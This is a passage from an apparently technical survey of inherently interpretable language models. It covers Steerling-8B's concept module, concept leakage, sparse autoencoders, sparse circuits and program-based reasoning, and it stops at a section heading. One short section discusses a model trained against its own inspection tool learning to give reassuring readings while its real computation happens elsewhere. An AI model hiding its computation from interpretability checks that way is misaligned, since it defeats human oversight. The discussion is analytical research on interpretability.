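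The two groups of concepts did not stay well separated. The independence loss fell from 1.91 after the main training run to 1.55 after mid-training, then rose to 2.86 when the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts in answers may differ more from those in the surrounding text, which makes them harder to predict.

Even with these losses, the model could use a named concept to pass along unrelated information. To limit this leakage, the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the correct labels, always at the start of the main run and half the time later on. They phased this out during mid-training because no labels are available when the model generates new text.

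### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes a given type of explanation meet five conditions. Applied to the invented example, these are:

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept is part of the computation that produces the output. | Europe supplies part of the logit of "euros". |
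| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it. | Removing Europe lowers the logit by 0.6, as the list implies. |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for this kind of change. | The new value for Europe is one that occurs in normal use. |
| Interpretation | The description matches what the concept represents. | "Europe" does not also stand for, say, a formal tone. |
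| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest. | Named concepts supply 3.6 of the 4.0, and the list shows the remaining 0.4. |

The first three conditions concern cause and effect inside the model, while interpretation and coverage concern how well the human description fits. A concept can satisfy one group of conditions and fail the other. For example, if a concept called "sports" also contains information about gender, the numbers still correctly predict the effect of changing it, but the name misleads the reader.

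In Steerling-8B, agreement is exact for changes made inside the concept module, but not for the usual method of steering the model, which adds a concept's embedding to earlier layers. Later layers then transform the embedding in ways that the simple sum does not describe.

### The cost of the constraint

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) compared language models with and without a concept module in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. Both kinds improved at nearly the same rate as computing power increased, with the concept models slightly behind. They described the bottleneck's penalty to text prediction as a "fixed tax", rather than one that grows with the size of the model.

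The technical report repeats the comparison with four model families: token-by-token models and block-based diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each of several compute budgets, Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable. They then fitted a curve of the form

*L*(*C*) = *a* · *C*^α,

where *C* is the amount of computation and a more negative α means faster improvement. Adding the concept module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for token-by-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models.

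The concept models appear to improve faster with size, but the researchers do not claim this as a real advantage. Every model used the same concept library, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. That share was too large in the smallest models, which makes the improvement with size look steeper. The results give no sign that the penalty grows with size, but because the slopes differ, they do not show that it stays constant either.

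Madsen and colleagues say the experiments cover three orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of 1,000, but the budgets they list for the four families run from 6 × 10^18 to about 3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10^22, extends the range much further, but the researchers compare it with other developers' models instead of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The loss predicted from the small models, 2.61, was fairly close to the measured 2.72.

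On benchmarks, Steerling-8B lands in the lower half of a group of similar-sized open models, which used between 2 and 16 times as much compute. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Base version, 7 benchmarks | Instruction-following version, 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
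| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of its peers, which fits Guide Labs' description of it as competitive for its compute. The instruction-following version scores about 26% below. None of these peers is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the design would work for those.

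The scores also can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models differ in many other ways. For instance, Steerling-8B's results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, began to fall partway through the main run. The researchers traced this to a schedule that masked too much of the text. Mid-training with a schedule that masked less, and with more mathematics and code, raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%. The small paired models are better evidence of the concepts' effect, since the members of each pair differ mainly in the concept module.

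### Whether larger models become easier to interpret

The more surprising claim is that interpretability improves with scale. Madsen and colleagues measured how well the model detects named concepts, how separate these are from the unnamed ones, how much of the prediction passes through concepts, and how well the words a concept promotes match its name. All four measures improved with compute. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), increasing model size mainly improves detection and separation, while adding training data mainly improves the match with names.

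Steerling-8B's low concept loss, 0.002, is hard to interpret because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any one passage. In the test of the labelling model, about eight concepts applied to each passage. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% on text kept out of training, which means that a concept that is present gets a higher score than one that is absent roughly 96% of the time.

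Guide Labs also reports that Steerling-8B separated named from unnamed concepts better than expected from extrapolating from smaller models, though this depends on the method of prediction. The measured independence loss, where lower is better, was 1.55, compared with 2.16 predicted by a curve based on total compute. A second fit, which treated model size and amount of data separately, described the small diffusion models more accurately but predicted a loss of 0.62, which would mean the large model did much worse than expected.

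### The share that passes through concepts

The module could in principle satisfy its equation while the leftover did nearly all the work. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure what share of each logit comes from concepts:

share = (|*k̂* · *W*(*y*)| + |*û* · *W*(*y*)|) / (|*k̂* · *W*(*y*)| + |*û* · *W*(*y*)| + |ε · *W*(*y*)|).

The average is 87.6% for the base version and 89.3% for the version that follows instructions. But the formula counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so these figures are upper limits on the share from named concepts. If 0.3 of the remaining 0.4 in the pens example came from unnamed concepts and 0.1 from the leftover, the formula would give 97.5%, although named concepts supply only 90%.

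The formula also uses absolute values, which can hide contributions that cancel out. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the leftover adds 1. The final logit is 1, the same as the leftover's contribution, yet the concepts' share under the formula is 91%.

Removing the leftover is a more direct test, but two versions of it gave different results. Guide Labs removed the leftover from the finished model, and scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. Madsen and colleagues instead trained a smaller model without any leftover from the start. It was clearly worse at predicting text, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Dropout may have trained the finished model to work without the leftover. Benchmarks with a few fixed answers may also require less detail than predicting arbitrary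 text.

Ismail and colleagues' 2025 design had no leftover, and they reported accuracy close to that of ordinary models. The later test makes it doubtful that a model can do without the leftover and lose so little accuracy. Guide Labs kept the leftover in Steerling-8B.

### What the exact equation leaves unexplained

Since the leftover ε restores everything the concepts miss, *h̄* is identical to the original hidden state *h*. When the model generates text normally, the module therefore only divides the information into parts, without restricting what reaches the output.

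Any hidden state can be divided this way. Someone could take an ordinary language model, label a random list of numbers "football", subtract it from the hidden state and call what is left the remainder. The contributions would still add up exactly to the logit, and removing "football" while keeping the remainder fixed would change the logit by exactly the predicted amount. So exactness alone doesn't show that a name is right or that the model needs the concept. For Steerling-8B, evidence for either claim has to come from the training losses, the quality of the names and the share of the prediction that comes from named concepts.

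The equation also describes only the last step, after 32 layers of an ordinary network have done most of the computation. For the pens problem, a concept list doesn't show how those layers arrived at 8 or why "arithmetic" was active. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to answer specific questions about the output, not that people can understand the whole model.

It is also uncertain whether the concept comes before the word choice. By the last layer, the hidden state may already strongly favour "euros", and the module may detect Europe because of that. The concept would then be a result of the word choice, even though removing it still lowers the logit. In a forum thread about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a commenter raised the related concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any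 causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong for the last step, since removing a concept does change the logit, but the concern still applies to the earlier layers.

One result from the main training run supports this doubt. When the researchers added concept embeddings to earlier layers, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module, no matter how strongly they were added. The researchers had to use mid-training to teach the model to respond to such changes.

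### Similar training data

Guide Labs also advertises that Steerling-8B can trace its output to training data. For each passage the model generates, a search system returns the most similar passages from the training text. The search index covers about 11 billion passages, but a different model computed their embeddings, so a small network has to translate Steerling-8B's hidden states into that model's format before the search.

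Madsen and colleagues say that such a search is meaningful if the similarity scores reflect the model's own representations, which is guaranteed when the same network handles both the search and the prediction. Their system doesn't use the same network for both. When they tested the index with 1,000 passages taken from it, the right passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compressed index works, but it doesn't test the translation from Steerling-8B.

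Even a perfect search would find only training examples that resemble the model's answer, whether or not they influenced it. A textbook exercise about the price of pens might closely resemble the answer but have had no effect on it, because thousands of other exercises taught the same thing. To establish influence, researchers would have to estimate how the answer would change if the model had trained without that exercise. Madsen and colleagues explicitly say they do not attempt this. Guide Labs was less careful in its announcement of the model, describing the feature as tracing the training data that "drove the output".

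## How features get their names and whether the names fit

The developers of Steerling-8B first listed 33,732 named concepts and then trained the model to have a variable for each. This guarantees that the list includes the concepts they want, but a trained variable may not match its name. Other researchers train a network first, then look for the quantities it computes with, called features, and name each feature after the text or images that activate it. These names are fitted to the evidence, but the network may have no feature for a concept that the user cares about, or may have features that no short name describes.

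### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most of the numbers in a hidden state have no consistent meaning, so researchers can't simply name each one. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its hidden state has numbers. In this account, each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden states, and the directions overlap.

For example, a hidden state of two numbers can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only "prices" is active, at strength 1, reading the state along the "prices" direction gives 1. Reading it along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which the network can ignore by treating negative values as zero. If "prices" and "arithmetic" are both active at strength 1, they interfere, and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at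 once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this overlap in a finished network. It turns a hidden state *v* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

*z* = σ(*E*(*v* − *b*)) and *v̂* = *Dz* + *b*.

Here *E*, *D* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero. Training minimises

*L* = ‖*v* − *v̂*‖² + λ · Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|,

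where the first term measures the rebuilding error and the second penalises active features. The original network stays unchanged throughout. Afterwards a person or a language model looks at what activates each feature and writes a name for it.

### Whether the network uses a recovered feature

This loss doesn't include the network's output, so an autoencoder can describe hidden states well using features that later layers ignore. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use "feature" for a direction that an autoencoder finds, for a component that later computation depends on, and for a property of the data, such as being a noun. A match between an autoencoder's direction and a property of the data doesn't show that the network computes with that direction.

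*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one half stayed frozen at random values. The partly frozen versions did only 3–8% worse at predicting concepts from groups of five features. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

A missing feature is also hard to interpret. If an autoencoder has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, it may have failed to learn one, or the model may not represent the bridge separately. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *TopK Language Models* and add that autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points learn different features.

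*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* measured how often features with well-fitting names could also steer a model's output. For each of the 65,536 features of an autoencoder trained on an image-recognition network, a tool chose the best name from a list of 1,197 concepts and scored the fit. The researchers then switched on each feature while a vision-language model described a blank white image in one word, and compared that word with the feature's name. Only 18.8% of the features scored above average on both measures, compared with the roughly 17% expected if the measures were unrelated, so a well-fitting name was a weak guide to whether a feature could steer the output.

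The autoencoder had features for 96.3% of the concepts on that list, but for only 28% of 20,000 common English words, many of which don't name anything visible. To address this, the researchers delete the features with the lowest combined scores and train a small concept bottleneck alongside the rest to supply concepts that the user wants but the remaining features lack. This raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average, though some of the gain probably comes from the deletion, since removing the lowest-scoring features raises the average.

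### Networks that compute with sparse features

A more thorough solution is to make the network itself sparse, so that nobody has to recover its features afterwards. Takahashi and colleagues keep only the 64 largest of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in a layer's output and set the others to zero. They do this in every layer except the last two, phasing it in over the first fifth of training. In one resulting model, a single number responds to words about work, and raising it makes the model write about work.

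They report that their models keep the capabilities of ordinary ones, but in their own results the models do much worse on some tests. In the largest pair, the ordinary model scored 64.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the sparse model scored 32.6%. On HellaSwag, the ordinary model scored 37.5% and the sparse model 27.9%. Guessing would score about 25% on both tests. On two of the other four tests, the sparse model roughly matched or slightly beat the ordinary one.

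Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer puts a bottleneck inside each layer. A layer in a modern language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The bottleneck sits just before the feed-forward part and works in three steps:

1. **Directions.** Each feature has a number, and a fixed rule derives its direction from the binary digits of that number. For each coordinate, the rule counts the ones among certain digits. An even count makes the coordinate positive and an odd count makes it negative. (A first group of features simply uses the existing coordinates.) Any two directions are almost at right angles, and because the computer can recalculate them when needed, it doesn't have to store an enormous table.
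2. **Selection.** The features form a hierarchy. The bottleneck scores all the features at the top level and keeps the strongest, then scores only the features below those, and so on.
3. **Rebuilding.** The bottleneck multiplies each surviving direction φᵢ by its strength *a*ᵢ, adds up the results, *x̂* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ · φᵢ, and passes on only this sum, rescaled to the size of the original input.

The feed-forward part can therefore use only the information that the selection kept. Attention still reads the full hidden state, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Mack and colleagues also tried a bottleneck before attention, but the features were harder to interpret.

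The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens of training text to predict text about as well as an ordinary model did after 3 billion. Each token also took 1.22 times as long to process, so training took roughly eight times as much computing time. Mack and colleagues estimate that a model of this size needs 8 to 14 times as much as an ordinary model. Their measurements for a model with about 200 million parameters give a ratio of about 14, so the upper end of the range may come from the smaller model.

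The features gave better control than those of a sparse autoencoder, since the researchers had to edit fewer of them to change the model's answer on three standard tasks. But they were harder to name, which shows that a network can depend on features that are difficult to describe. In a test of automatically written descriptions, they scored 0.796, compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of autoencoder. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually stood for unrelated things, so the researchers counted them as two features.

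In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the connections sparse instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

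One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects an opening mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested and stores the depth as a single number. The model calculates this number by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this description is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The researchers tested this, and the model made that mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake is stronger evidence for a name than a rating of how well the name seems to fit.

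Gao and colleagues spent about a working day interpreting each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Some features in their circuits still mix several concepts, and others, like nesting depth, carry information in their strength as well as in whether they are active. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the weights left in a sparse model can be explained one by one, far more than in an ordinary model.

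### Concept leakage

A feature's strength can also carry information unrelated to its name. In Madsen and colleagues' example of this concept leakage, a "sports" variable also contains information about gender.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concept "sports" has a value of 0.9 in reports about men's matches and 0.6 in reports about women's. Each unit of "sports" adds 2 to the logit of "he", so the concept adds 1.8 for the men's reports and 1.2 for the women's. Removing the concept lowers the logit by exactly these amounts. Both kinds of report are equally about sport, and the difference of 0.6 comes from gender. The equation doesn't show this, so a reader would conclude that the topic of sport makes "he" more likely.

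Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when nothing in training encourages it. They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values could not help tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers trained one network to predict the concepts, froze it, and trained a second network to tell odd from even using only the two predicted probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

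The probabilities were informative because they depend on how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5. An image of a 9 may get a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than an image of a 0 does, although both probabilities are low. The first network was never trained on the odd-or-even task, so nothing in its training rewarded encoding the answer.

Leakage can be greater when the network learns the concepts and the task together and an important concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. They gave the model named concepts for only two of the numbers. The true yes-or-no values of those concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.999, so the values it produced for the two concepts must also have carried information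 about the third number.

Two remedies did not prevent leakage. Adding an unnamed slot for the missing concept failed because the slot did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes contained information about the named ones. Removing correlations between concepts also failed, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. Steerling-8B uses both unnamed concepts and a penalty on correlation, but neither rules out leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues tested small classifiers, so their results don't show how much Steerling-8B leaks.

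### Measuring leakage

Recent work measures leakage by comparing a predicted concept *ĉ* with its true value *c*. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the formula as

leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *y* is the label that the model has to predict. *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the digit experiment, the true concepts reveal nothing about whether a digit is odd, so everything that the predicted probabilities reveal counts as leakage. A similar formula compares pairs of concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the formula for labels and adds a measure of purity, which checks whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other.

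A low leakage score is not always a good sign, because a model that does not use its concepts is also likely to score low. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found leakage of 0.052 in a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 in a version that represents uncertainty about each concept. Another design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so if the model still answers well, the information must be leaking to the output some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a label-free bottleneck, which doesn't use human concept labels, leaked strongly.

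Ordinary training doesn't prevent leakage because it rewards a variable for containing the right information without penalising extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a distinction between a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about the concept, and a minimal one, which contains nothing else.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against eliminating all leakage, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to such a list will be inaccurate. For example, a classifier can't recognise reptiles if nobody listed scales as a concept. He considers some leakage harmless if the model is trained to give good answers when people correct its concepts. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to correct an output, but a person who reads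 "sports" to learn why the model wrote "he" is still misled. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list.

### Testing Steerling-8B's names on people

A language model wrote the names in Steerling-8B's library, and a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of words. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested the names on people. For each concept they listed the words most strongly associated with it, using the ratio

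lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w*).

Lift is how often word *w* appears in passages labelled with concept *c*, divided by how often it appears overall. If a word makes up 1% of the words in those passages but 0.01% of all words, its lift is 100.

In the first phase, nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts from different subject areas, without the machine's names. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. In 55% of the 303 responses the rating was 4 or 5, and in 17% it was 1 or 2, meaning the person found the words incoherent or noisy.

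In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same lists, this time for 34 concepts. They didn't know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. The candidates included two kinds of distractor, both names of different but related concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 3.98 | 205 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 | 402 |
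| Concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| Nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately vague filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The machine's names received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for the human names. In direct comparisons, the machine's name had a 62% chance of beating a human one. The machine's average lead was 0.22 points on the least coherent word lists and over 0.5 on the others. Madsen and colleagues take the smaller lead on the least coherent lists as a sign that the machine is naming real patterns, since a model that invented plausible names should do equally well on meaningless lists.

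The result is good evidence that the machine's names usually fit the words associated with them, but it covers only about 0.1% of the library. The human names may be a weak standard for comparison, because people sometimes had to name technical topics outside their expertise. The language model had also worked from different evidence, samples of the short tags that make up each concept.

The larger limitation is that the study did not involve the trained model. The word lists came from labelled passages, so the ratings measure how well the names match the labels. If "sports" appears above a list such as "league", "coach" and "goal", people will rightly give it a high score. Their ratings can't show whether Steerling-8B's "sports" variable also encodes gender.

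Another measure does examine the trained model. For a sample of concepts, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits each concept raises most, and a language model rated how well they matched the concept's name. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. But this measure covers only the strongest effects. A "sports" concept could score 5 because it raises "league" and "coach" most, and still raise the logit of "he" slightly more in some reports than in others.

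### Whether the model only looks interpretable

The forum commenter who objected to the Guide Labs model called its training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the same tool that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way could learn to produce reassuring readings while its real computation happens elsewhere.

The architecture answers the causal part of this objection for the last step, but not the semantic part, which is whether the variable represents the concept it is named after. The concept loss trains the "sports" value to be high when a passage has that label and low when it doesn't. Values of 0.9 and 0.6 both indicate that the concept is present, and the loss penalises the lower one only slightly. Meanwhile, the text loss rewards any difference between them that helps predict the next word, even one unrelated to sports. Using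 the correct labels for part of training reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

The token ratings are some evidence against the idea that the model only looks interpretable. No loss directly trained the "sports" concept to promote words about sport, so a match between the promoted words and the name doesn't just repeat the training labels. But it shows only that the name describes part of what the variable does. To test for leakage, where the variable also carries information its name leaves out, someone could collect passages that are equally about sport and see if the value of "sports" predicts whether they are about men or women. None of Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability measures tests for this kind of leakage.

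## Programs and plans as intermediate steps

An interpreter runs a line of code such as `12 / 3` by published rules, so nothing about what the line does is hidden, whereas a concept's name may leave out some of what the concept does. In executable reasoning, a language model writes something formal, such as a program or a set of logical statements, and a separate deterministic tool works out the answer from it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) calls these two stages planning and execution. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the model reasons in ordinary text and performs both stages itself. The paper found that written reasoning helps with symbolic problems largely because it improves execution, but that a dedicated solver executes plans better.

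### Modules with names

The idea is older than language models that can write code. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, answered questions about images by assembling a new network for each question. A grammar parser analyses the question, and software uses the result to connect small networks called modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the layout is

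`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`.

One module marks the red regions and another marks the circles. A third shifts the marked circles upward, `combine` keeps the overlap with the red regions, and `measure` checks whether anything is left.

The researchers trained all the modules together, using only the final answers. They call the module names "a notational convenience", because the only pressure on `attend[red]` to find red is that doing so helps the network answer correctly. On artificial images of coloured shapes, the network answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. The colour modules seemed to behave as named.

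Photographs were harder. The modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of an earlier network given only the question. Adding a second network that processes the question directly raised the full system's score to 54.8%. That network can guess "brown" when asked the colour of a bear, so it resembles the remainders in concept bottlenecks.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network's modules do what their names suggest. The network judged whether sentences about pairs of photographs were true. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers. In one example, `find[dogs]` missed a dog because it had merged finding dogs with filtering them by colour, but the network still correctly answered "false".

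To measure this, experts marked the correct output of every module in 536 examples. The researchers calculated an F1 score, which is 1 if a module selects all the right objects and no others. The network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11. The best possible score was 0.89, because the modules had to choose from a fixed set of candidate regions. The researchers had supplied correct programs, so the low score was not caused by errors in the programs.

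Part of the problem was a counting module that had access to the image and so could do the other modules' work. The researchers replaced it with a simpler one, trained `find` and `filter` in advance on labelled objects, and hid the rest of the sentence from each module. Without this last change, `find[llamas]` missed every llama in one picture, presumably because it had access to the word "eating" and searched for llamas that were eating. Together the changes raised the F1 score to 0.47, but accuracy fell to 68.7%. Many of the modules' names still described their behavior poorly.

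### Programs for an interpreter

Ordinary code avoids this problem because operations such as division don't need to be trained. Chen, Ma and colleagues developed *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022) at about the same time as PAL, the similar method behind the pens program. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few questions with finished programs, then asked it to write a program for a new question. The gain is largest for long calculations. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, whereas a program can express all 50 in a loop of a few lines.

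These are the percentages of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions about financial reports (FinQA):

| What Codex wrote | School mathematics | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 63.1 | 40.4 |
| Program | 71.6 | 64.5 |
| Program with variables named a, b, c | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Single equation | 45.8 | 58.9 |

Adding a calculator raised the text version's score on school mathematics to only 65.4%. The later model GPT-4 scored much higher with both methods, but still did better with programs (97.2%) than with text (92.0%).

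Python treats a variable called `sold_eggs` exactly like one called `a`, so descriptive names don't affect how the program runs. They help the model write the right program and help readers understand it, but the interpreter doesn't check that a name matches its value, so a variable called `groups` could contain a price.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach beyond arithmetic. The model breaks a question into smaller questions in English and writes code under each. For the pens, it might write "How many groups of three are there?" above `groups = 12 / 3`. A solver then runs the code, using Python for mathematics, a logic language for questions that combine several facts, or a planner for a robot's actions. The method outperformed ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten benchmarks.

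However, the solver ignores the English comments, so if a comment and the code disagree, the answer follows the code, even though most readers will find the comment easier to understand. Chen and colleagues had a related problem when they asked for programs without giving examples. The model sometimes reasoned in comments instead of in code, so they made comments less likely by lowering the logit of the symbol that begins one.

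### From a picture to an answer

Python has no built-in way to interpret photographs, so a program about a photograph has to call trained networks. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which gives the language model GPT-3 sample instructions with matching programs and has it write a program for a new instruction without access to the image. Each line of the program calls one of 20 modules, such as an object detector or a cropping tool. VisProg then displays the input and output of every step.

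ViperGPT works similarly but writes ordinary Python. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, illustrate it with a picture of two children and a number of muffins, and the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. Codex receives the question and a description of the available functions, but not the picture. In simplified form, it writes:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
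kids = image.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

The first line calls an object detector, which returns eight image regions. The second line returns two. Python counts the regions in each list, divides 8 by 2 and returns 4. A reader can check that the regions show eight muffins and two children. A reader can also use the code to predict the answer for other pictures. Since `//` rounds down, nine muffins and two children would still give 4.

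On GQA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps, ViperGPT answered 48.1% correctly. BLIP-2, the vision model it uses for simple questions, scored 44.7% when it answered the full questions directly. VisProg reached 50.5% on a smaller selection of GQA questions, compared with 47.8% for its vision model alone. Splitting up the questions helped both systems slightly, but about half of their answers were still wrong.

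Surís and colleagues also checked whether the steps mattered by replacing one module at a time with a version that returned no useful information, such as a detector that always returned the whole image. They then measured how far performance fell on a task of locating described objects. Vision modules and Python functions were similarly important.

### What execution guarantees

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". The argument for this runs as follows:

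1. The answer is whatever the tool returns when it runs the program.
2. The tool follows fixed rules and receives no input that the reader can't inspect.
3. Each operation does what its name leads the reader to expect.
4. Therefore, the program shows the reader how the answer came about.

All of this holds for `12 / 3 * 2`, but in the muffin example the operations may not do what their names suggest. `find("kid")` is a neural network with millions of weights, and the program doesn't show why the network selected one region and ignored another. A ViperGPT program can even include a line that queries GPT-3 about whether a drink contains alcohol. That line is easy to read, but how GPT-3 reaches its answer is as opaque as it is for any other answer from a language model.

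Unlike the modules of 2015, these networks learned their tasks separately, so none could learn to do part of another's task. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) returns to training vision models inside programs, starting with programs that call one such model and increasing to four calls. If that training rewards only correct final answers, the modules could again learn to do something other than the tasks they are named for.

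Some systems take further steps to get from the tool's output to an answer. For a multiple-choice problem about two trains, Chen and colleagues' program calculated that the trains would meet after 2.05 hours, and the language model then converted this into a time of day and chose an option. VisProg's 50.5% comes from a vote among five runs, each with its own program. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LINC, a logic system that takes a majority vote over several translations of a question. Voting cancels out some errors, but it also means that no single program explains the answer.

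Even when a program is executed perfectly, the guarantee doesn't cover the step from the question to the program. *Logic-LM* (2023), which passes logic puzzles to a solver, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) treats error-free translation as an idealised case and loosens the logical rules when a translation fails. This produces more answers, but they no longer follow strictly from the formal text.

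Suppose the model writes `12 * 2` for the pens problem. The program runs without an error message and returns 24. It is faithful to the execution because it describes exactly how the system got 24, but it uses the price of three pens as the price of one. A reader can catch this error by comparing the program with the question, but the interpreter can't, because it never receives the question.

A program can also return the right answer without solving the problem correctly. For 12 pens, `12 - 2 * 2` returns 8, but the same formula would price 15 pens at 11 euros instead of 10. `print(8)` is also a valid program, and its answer follows from its only line. A model that had already arrived at 8 internally could write either of these programs or a sensible-looking one that fits the number. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage of their method remains opaque.

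In practice, many errors arise because the program doesn't match the question. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on another set of questions about financial reports. The program used wrong values in 47% of them, had wrong logic in 33%, and had both problems in 15%. They judged the answers in the remaining 5% to be correct after all. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 GQA samples and found that wrong programs were the largest source of error, affecting 16% of the samples.

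Some systems make the translation easier to check by showing each formal line next to the sentence it represents. In a sample puzzle with made-up words from *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), the formal rule that no "dumpus" is red appears beside its English source. This layout doesn't show premises that the translation left out, so the reader also has to check that every relevant sentence in the question has a formal counterpart.

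### Pictures drawn from a plan

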